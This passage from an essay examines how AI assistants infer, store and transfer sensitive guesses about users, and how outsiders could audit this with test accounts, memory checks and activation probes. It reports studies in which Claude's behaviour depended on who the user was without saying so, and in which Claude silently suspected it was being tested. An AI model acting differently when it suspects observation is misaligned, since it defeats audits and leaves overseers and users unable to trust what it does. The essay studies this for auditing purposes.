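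That buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI chose it as the initial bidder. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company asked the court to keep its financial backer's name confidential. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale and that the court ordered a privacy ombudsman to review it.

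On 2 December Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will run the service and users will keep their chats. It also says that accounts of people under 18 will not transfer. The court plans to hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

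The users chose Character.AI, and its promises about their data may offer little protection once somebody else owns that data. The new owner may be responsible, but deletion protects users either way. Even excluding minors' data from the sale depends on knowing which users are minors, and the data of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 may be sold along with the adults' data.

There is a reasonable case for transferring the chats, because somebody who has spent two years writing a story with a character would be upset to lose it. That reason is much weaker for risk scores, which users never asked for and may never have seen. A score from last spring is also little evidence of who is in danger now, so the new owner would have a poor argument for needing it to protect people.

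Even if the scores were deleted, a buyer with the chats could easily produce new ones, as Garimella's labelling of ChatGPT notes suggests. An effective rule on what to keep therefore has to cover old chats as well as conclusions. Deleting the conclusions still helps, because a buyer then can't sort people by risk without first deciding to analyse their chats.

Saved notes can also move to another company while the first is financially healthy. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to bring memories from other assistants into Gemini. Gaertner writes that these memories contain less of what people said than of "what a system decided you meant". If someone moves a mistaken note to a second assistant and later corrects it in the first, the mistake will remain in the second.

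A company should therefore save an inference only if it would be acceptable for that inference to pass to an owner the company didn't choose. Otherwise, the assistant should use the inference only in the current conversation, if at all, and then discard it.

### Asking, or giving conditional advice

An assistant can often give good advice without guessing facts about the person. Suppose a woman asks about isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and her earlier questions hint that she is pregnant. The assistant can tell her not to take the drug if she is pregnant or might become pregnant, which is good advice whether the probability that she is pregnant is 8% or 83%.

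If the assistant gives that warning to everyone who asks about the drug, then in the terms of Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{pregnant})}{P(\text{warning} \mid \text{not pregnant})} = 1,$$

so somebody reading over her shoulder learns nothing from it. Suppose instead that the assistant always warned pregnant women but only 5% of other people. The ratio would be 20, and if 1 user in 100 is pregnant, seeing the warning would raise the probability from 1% to 17%. The safest way to choose a warning is therefore by the question and not by the person.

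Conditional advice becomes unreadable when there are too many conditions. If a drug is risky for people with any of a dozen illnesses, the assistant should instead ask everyone whether they have health conditions or take other medicines, and let them decide what to tell it. But refusing to answer can itself reveal something, and a woman who doesn't know she is pregnant won't mention it, though a warning about possible pregnancy would still reach her.

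Over a month, a man might ask an assistant about forgetting names, getting lost while driving and arranging a power of attorney. He may be worried about his mother or about himself. More questions might never reveal which, because he could ask the same things in either case. Asking him who the questions are about would settle it at once.

If he is asking about his mother, she hasn't agreed to having her health recorded in his account, so the assistant can use the information in that conversation without saving it. If he asks it to remember, a note that he is helping his mother arrange a power of attorney would be more useful than "mother has dementia", which no doctor has diagnosed.

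The hardest case is a woman who shares a tablet with a violent husband. She asks how to open a bank account he can't see, whether there are night buses to Leeds and what flats cost near her sister. An assistant that realises she is planning to leave could help her leave safely. But a saved note about her plan could get her killed, and deleting the chat might not delete the note. A ban on sensitive topics might not catch it, because Claude's ordinary memory includes "the people and places in your work and life", and flats near a sister in Leeds seem to fit that description. Showing her every inference would be even worse, because her husband could open the same page.

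If a woman asks about flats and about hiding an account from her partner, the assistant should use what it infers about her situation, but carefully. It could tell her, as it could tell anyone who asks about hiding an account from a partner, that other people may be able to read the conversation, and explain how to use a temporary chat or a safer device. It shouldn't mention violence unless she does, and it should save nothing, including her questions about flats. She will have to explain her situation again next time, which is a real inconvenience if she is in a hurry, but it would be much worse if her partner found out.

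Immigration status is easier to handle. If a man asks whether he can travel to a wedding abroad while his visa application is pending, the answer may depend on his status. The assistant can give an answer for each of two or three possible statuses, so he can read the one that applies without putting his own status on record.

Anthropic's refusal to save immigration status even on request is harder to justify, because it overrides the user's choice. Somebody with a secure visa might want Claude to remember when it expires. But they can put the date in a calendar, whereas a person who misjudges the risk could face deportation if the authorities obtained the note. Neither can know who will own the data or what the law will be in five years. The ban seems worth the small inconvenience, though it covers only the memory. The original conversation may still be in the company's logs, and a court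 could order the company to produce it.

### Which acts to allow

The table below applies this reasoning to guesses only. An assistant should usually remember what people tell it about themselves if they ask it to. E marks answers that rest mainly on published evidence, such as error rates, and J marks those that rest mainly on judgement about harms and benefits. Only 10 of the 45 answers are marked E, and the three for hobbies depend on Monteiro and colleagues' study of 18 people. Researchers have often measured how accurate guesses are, but much less often what happens to people after a company saves a guess about them.

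| Guess about the user | Draw | Use | State | Keep | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and tastes | Yes (E) | Yes (E) | Yes (J) | Yes, if the user can edit it (J) | Ask first (E) |
| Pregnancy | Only if the question calls for it (J) | Prefer warnings that everyone gets (J) | Only after she mentions it (J) | No (J) | Only if she approves the message, hints included (E) |
| Cancer or another rare illness | Only in trials with volunteers (E) | No, give the usual advice for the symptoms (E) | No (E) | No (J) | No (J) |
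| Religion, sexuality or politics | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) | No (J) |
| Immigration status | No, set out the possibilities (J) | No (J) | No (J) | Never (J) | Never (J) |
| Suicide risk | From what the person writes, not from search patterns (E) | Yes, to reply with more care (J) | Ask, don't announce (J) | Only the person's own words, dated, for a short time (E) | Only to someone the user chose (J) |
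| Being under 18 | Yes (J) | Yes, for safer settings (J) | Yes, with a way to appeal (J) | Until the user proves their age (J) | No (J) |
| Violence at home | If it helps the user stay safe (J) | Prefer advice that everyone gets (J) | Only after the user mentions it (J) | No (J) | Only at the user's request (J) |
| Illness that may be a relative's | Ask whom the question concerns (E) | In that conversation (J) | In that conversation (J) | No (J) | No (J) |

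## How outsiders could check what an assistant infers

The rule "Do not keep inferred health conditions" is one of the easier ones to test, because breaking it means storing something. To check whether a company's assistant follows the rule, an outsider could set up invented users, have them ask the six questions that suggest a pregnancy, and see whether the assistant saves that guess. A full audit would repeat the test with other conditions, since software that filters out pregnancy might still save a guess about diabetes.

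The auditor first has to decide what counts as a violation. A note reading "user is pregnant" is one if the user never said so. A note reading "user asked which soft cheeses are unpasteurised" accurately records what happened, but six such notes would let a reader work out the pregnancy, so the auditor should count the two kinds separately. The auditor also has to decide how to treat old chats, because an assistant that can search them can draw the same conclusion again next month without having stored it. These definitions should be settled before the auditor looks at any results, because afterwards the company and its critics would each prefer the one that suited them.

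### Accounts that differ only in their questions

The audit starts with four kinds of account:

1. Series accounts ask the six questions over seven weeks, mixed in with ordinary chats about recipes and spreadsheets.
2. Comparison accounts have the same ordinary chats, plus six questions of similar length and tone that don't suggest any illness or pregnancy.
3. Split accounts each ask only one of the six questions. If the pregnancy turns up in the series accounts but not in these, the assistant probably combined the questions.
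4. Disclosure accounts state the pregnancy and ask the assistant to remember it. If the auditor's methods can't find it even there, finding nothing in the other accounts proves very little.

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) used a similar design on five models that anyone can download. For each of 50 scenarios, the researchers wrote matched conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, stated the trait outright, or contained only neutral filler. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The neutral conversations let the researchers separate the effect of a hint from what a model would have suggested anyway. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White changed none.

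The auditor should assign the question series to accounts at random and use the same subscription, country and times of day for all of them. A work email address could also spoil the test. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude identical tasks from 280 users, identified by name, email address and profession. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. An auditor who signs up from a safety institute may therefore find out how the assistant treats safety researchers rather than how it treats other users.

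### Reading the memory

After seven weeks, plus time for any background software to run, the auditor copies everything each account shows about its memory. A note about a pregnancy in a series account is clear evidence of a violation, but an empty page is much weaker evidence that there was none. In Jarin and colleagues' test, ChatGPT's memory page showed only about half of the kinds of detail they eventually recovered. Some replies also have a list called Sources, which shows the chats, notes and files behind them, but OpenAI says it "may not show every factor".

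The auditor can also ask the assistant what it remembers about particular subjects. In that test, this revealed details missing from the page. Asking whether it makes guesses about people's health is less useful, because the assistant must then describe its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the most advanced models' predictions about themselves were about as accurate for smaller models as for the models making them. One would therefore expect roughly the same answer, "I don't make assumptions about your health", from any assistant, whether or not it makes them.

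The auditor's questions can also contaminate the account. "Do you remember whether I'm pregnant?" adds a strong hint about pregnancy to an account that had only weak ones. The auditor should ask such questions last, or ask them from duplicate accounts.

### Neutral questions, a second reader and deletion

A guess that the memory page leaves out may still affect later answers. So testers next use each account to ask the same neutral questions, such as what to cook for Saturday's dinner or where to spend a long weekend. They ask each question several times because the answers vary, and they do this before asking any direct question about pregnancy. A grader then compares the answers without knowing which account they came from.

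The grader should look for differences that reflect the suspected inference, because an account that has asked about soft cheese may simply get more cheese recipes. Yan and colleagues measured both how far the recommended films changed and what share of them fitted the stereotype. Similarly, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which looked at whether ChatGPT adapts its answers to political views it has inferred, used a similarity score and also analysed the answers themselves. For pregnancy, the auditor could decide in advance to count the menus that contain no raw fish, unpasteurised cheese or alcohol.

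This step can reveal a hidden guess only if the assistant uses that guess. An unused note would not affect a dinner menu, but the company's next owner could still read it. Outsiders also can't tell from the menu whether the assistant had stored the conclusion or had just searched the old chats and drawn it again.

The auditor then gives the text recovered from each account's memory to a second model and asks it which health condition the user is most likely to have. As Huang and colleagues did with replies, the auditor subtracts the rate at which the model guesses pregnancy for the comparison accounts from the rate for the other accounts. The auditor has to choose the ordinary chats carefully, since one about buying a pram for a niece would spoil the comparison.

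A second reader catches a memory that names no condition but records folic acid, soft cheese and a cancelled scuba course, which together suggest pregnancy. The assistant may never have made that inference, so this step measures only what a thief or a buyer could learn from the memory, which matters in its own right. If the reader finds nothing, a better model might still recognise a condition that this one missed.

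Finally, the auditor deletes the data in two stages. The auditor first deletes the notes but keeps the chats, and repeats the earlier tests. OpenAI says that if someone turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history. If a deleted pregnancy note comes back in this way, the software has inferred the pregnancy again from the old questions. The auditor then deletes the chats too. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so the auditor should repeat the tests more than a month later.

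If the assistant still left raw fish off its menus after that, it would be a serious finding. Ordinary menus would show only that the assistant had stopped using the data, because the company could still have a copy in a backup or a safety summary.

### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose the auditor runs 300 series accounts and finds no violations. If the true rate is *p* and the accounts are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by

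$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099 \approx \frac{3}{300}$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large audit that finds no violations, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives this approximate upper limit. But a 1% rate would still produce 100,000 violations in ten million conversations like those tested. To show with the same confidence that the number would be below 1,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials with no violations.

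Testing new wordings, conditions and languages would add more information than repeating the same question series. Each trial takes seven weeks to plan and run, so testers might write ten series and run each 30 times. If the assistant always treats the same series the same way, those 300 runs amount to only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. Real assistants vary from run to run, so the right figure would lie somewhere in between.

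The calculation also assumes that the auditor detects every violation. If the auditor detects only half, the bound doubles to about 2%, or 200,000 in ten million. The auditor can estimate the detection rate from the disclosure accounts, but the estimate is probably too high, because a pregnancy the user asked the assistant to remember should be easier to find than one the assistant inferred.

Showing that a company is breaking its rule takes far less evidence than showing that it is following it. A single unmistakable note disproves "never". When the evidence is less clear, the auditor can pair each series account with a comparison account. Suppose that in six pairs the second model guesses pregnancy only for the series account, and that the reverse never happens. If the questions made no difference, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six pairs pointing that way. Small changes in the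 answers are harder to detect. If 50% of the comparison accounts' menus are safe in pregnancy and 55% of the series accounts' are, the auditor needs about 1,560 independent menus from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Donated records and the right of access

Donated histories let researchers study real illnesses and combinations of questions that an auditor inventing users would not have thought of. They may also cover years, so the researchers don't have to wait seven weeks.

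People who donate their chats are not typical users. Dash and colleagues studied 80 people who joined through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Of these, 58 were men, 53 were under 35 and only two were 65 or older. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but weighting can't correct for people who refuse to donate because of what their chats contain.

Suppose that 10% of users have asked questions that hint at an illness, and that the assistant has saved a guess about a fifth of them, or 2% of all users. If users with such hints are a third as likely as everyone else to donate their data, they will make up only 3.6% of donors, and the study will find saved guesses about 0.7% of donors. Weighting by age and gender wouldn't correct this, because a 30-year-old woman who is hiding an illness may refuse while another 30-year-old woman agrees.

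Donation also depends on what companies hand over. ChatGPT's downloads apparently no longer include memory entries, so a donor may have to make a formal legal request for them. In Europe, the right to access one's data appears to cover stored inferences as well as chats. Mondaq's *The new guidelines on data access requests* reports that the EU's board of data-protection authorities considers the right to extend to data the company has observed or derived. Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* quotes a ruling that people can obtain extracts from documents or databases, or even whole documents, if they need them to exercise their rights effectively. That could help someone who can't tell from a note alone which chat led to it. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) confirmed a similar right to inferences in California.

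The limits of the European right are less clear. *Tell me something new*, a legal analysis of rights over inferred data, warns that these rights may quickly conflict with trade secrets and with other people's privacy. A note about a user's pregnant wife, for example, contains her data as well as his.

An auditor could also send access requests from the test accounts, but a real volunteer would have to hold each account because an invented person has no legal rights. If the reply contained no inferences, the company might have none or might have left them out. The disclosure accounts can reveal some omissions, since a reply is incomplete if it leaves out a pregnancy that the user asked the assistant to remember.

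### Sensitive facts and unreliable labels

An auditor checking whether a company stores inferred conditions, such as pregnancy, has to read the user's chats and any uploaded files to see whether the user disclosed the condition. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the user is actually pregnant, because a stored guess breaks the rule whether it is right or wrong. Measuring how often the guesses are wrong is more intrusive, because it requires users' real diagnoses, which the rule is meant to protect.

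Testing with invented users avoids the problem, but it can't measure how accurate the guesses are for real people. Volunteers with confirmed diagnoses, like the women in the London cancer study, would be a better source. Researchers should label the volunteers' notes on computers they control. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label their donors' notes. This gave OpenAI little information it didn't already have, but sending the notes to a competitor's model would have given another company a record of people's illnesses.

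Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of notes contain an inferred condition, and a labelling model recognises 90% of these but also flags 5% of the other notes. It will flag 5.85% of all notes, nearly six times the true share. The auditor can correct for this:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{5.85\% - 5\%}{90\% - 5\%} = 1\%$$

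The correction works only if the auditor knows the false-positive rate accurately. An auditor who thought it was 4% would estimate the share of violations at 2.2%, while one who thought it was 6% would get a negative number. Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 harmless notes checked by hand. Dash and colleagues' check of GPT-4o's privacy labels covered only 100, all in English.

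Using several models can reduce the work. To decide which of a user's needs mattered for which task, Huang and colleagues asked three models to judge 660 combinations separately. The models agreed on all but 36, which the researchers checked by hand. But if all three models made the same mistake, nobody would have caught it. A person should therefore read all the flagged notes to remove most of the false alarms, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many violations the models missed.

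### Why answers can't show that a model made no guess

A rule against drawing an inference is much harder to check than a rule against keeping one. Suppose one assistant never works out that a user is pregnant, while another does, but its company has trained it not to let this affect its answers. If both give the same answers to every question, outsiders can't tell them apart by testing those answers. An answer adapted to pregnancy can show that a model drew the inference, but outsiders can't rule the inference out from ordinary answers, however many they collect.

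Reading the reasoning that some models write before they answer isn't a conclusive check either. In their main experiment, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials, even though its behaviour depended on who the user was. They had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions, but the explicit mentions were too rare to explain the differences in behaviour.

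Another problem with asking the model afterwards is that the question may cause the inference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a follow-up question lets a model put together clues that it hadn't combined when it wrote its answer. For these reasons, some researchers look inside the model instead.

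### What probes can read

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as the user's gender. For a list of activations *h*, a simple linear probe calculates the probability of each possible answer *k* as

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

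The probe learns the weights *w* and *b* from conversations for which the researchers know the right answer. If it then does well on new conversations, the activations contain information about the trait.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open model. The best probes were right for 94% to 98% of test conversations, which looked like good evidence that the model represents these traits. The researchers also built a dashboard that showed users the model's apparent estimate of them and let them change it.

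Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of that accuracy came from the wording of the conversations. A classifier that used only counts of words and letter sequences, with no language model, was right for 92% to 98% of them. Garg calls this the floor and measures how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

$$\text{share of the room filled} = \frac{\text{probe's accuracy} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

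For gender, the probe scored 94% and word counts scored 92%, so the probe closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. For education, it did slightly worse than word counts. Language models had played the users in these conversations, with instructions to reflect the trait, so their wording revealed it. Garg concludes that the accuracy figures neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate of the user. An auditor who trained a probe on people who write "now that I'm expecting" would have the same problem, and the probe might be useless for the six questions.

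Chen and colleagues' best results also came from adding a prompt about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) did the same by ending the text with a sentence that begins "I think the" and stops just before naming the trait. Such a prompt leads the model to guess, so the probe may measure what the model can infer when prompted rather than what it had inferred while answering. Chen and colleagues' other probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, all scored below Garg's floor. *Reading Between the Prompts* made one useful improvement by training its probes with a "no information" option. Without that option, a probe has to assign every user a trait, so it can't show when the model has inferred nothing.

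Probes can also fail on conversations unlike those they were trained on. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on messages that began with an explicit clue about the user. Their average F1 score was 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but between 0.39 and 0.43 on conversations without such clues. Probes trained on conversations without these clues scored about 0.7 on them. Holmov and colleagues call those conversations natural, but more than half of their collection consisted of adversarial prompts. They also treated the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as the truth. This is a sensible way to find out what a model infers, rather than whether it is right, but it again relies on asking the model.

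They had to choose their 13 traits in advance, and pregnancy was not one of them. Other researchers have tried to avoid such lists by turning activations into ordinary language. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained software to compress a model's activations into a few concepts and answer questions such as whether the assistant is assuming a particular gender. The concepts can be hard to interpret. In one example with a male user, two were labeled as being about the names Jeff and Luis. The researchers tested the method on one small open model, using noisy labels based on whether that model's answers about a user were consistent.

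Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model to describe Claude's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed traits of users that the conversation only implied, such as their gender or occupation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 once answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which the questions had been translated but not the replies.

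This is the most promising of these methods for an auditor, because nobody has to decide beforehand which inferences to look for. But the descriptions contain many false statements. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several points in a conversation are more likely to be true. A single description that mentions a baby due in May could be made up, so the auditor would have to check whether such descriptions appear more often for the series accounts than for the comparison accounts.

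The same method showed that in 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the transcripts contained signs that Claude suspected a test. In seven of those ten, Claude never said so. If an audit uses invented users, the assistant may detect it and take more care with health information than it normally would.

Auditors can also find nothing because they looked in the wrong place. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a model's inferences about a user do not occur at a fixed position in the text, so a probe that reads only the last word could miss them.

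A positive result from a probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, either. Yan and colleagues compared activations after hints with activations after neutral filler. The larger the difference, the more the film recommendations tended to change, with a correlation of up to 0.87. When they removed the difference while the model was writing, the recommendations changed less, at least for some models and traits. An experiment like this can show that an inference affects the answers, which a probe alone can't. But a model might register that questions about cheese and ibuprofen resemble those of pregnant women without ever using the resemblance. Whether that counts as drawing an inference is a question of definition that measurement can't settle.

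### Who could see what

Researchers can run probes on open models, but not on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini unless the companies let them in. What an auditor can check therefore depends largely on who the auditor is:

| Auditor | Could see | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own chats, memory page and reply to an access request | Anything the company leaves out, and how it treats other people |
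| Outside researchers | Test accounts, donated histories and the activations of open models | The stored memory behind the page, and the activations of commercial models |
| Regulators | Stored data, internal documents and deletion records that they can order a company to produce | Things they don't know to ask for or lack the staff to analyse |
| Assessors with inside access | Stored memory, the software that writes it, activations and totals for all accounts | Whatever their agreement with the company excludes |

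Inside access would largely solve the problem of sample size, because an assessor could search the memory of every account instead of just 300. Labelling would still be a problem, because a model that wrongly flagged 5% of ten million harmless notes would produce 500,000 false alarms. The assessor would still have to check a sample by hand. Some notes in that sample would concern real illnesses, and their owners would not have agreed to let an assessor read them.

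Assessors also depend on the company for access, whereas outside researchers can set up matched accounts without telling it. The two approaches work better together. Researchers could run the test accounts, record what the memory pages show, and give a regulator the account numbers. The regulator could order the company to produce everything it had stored about those accounts, including backups and safety summaries, and could then compare that with what the pages showed. Because the users are invented, the records would contain no real person's private information.
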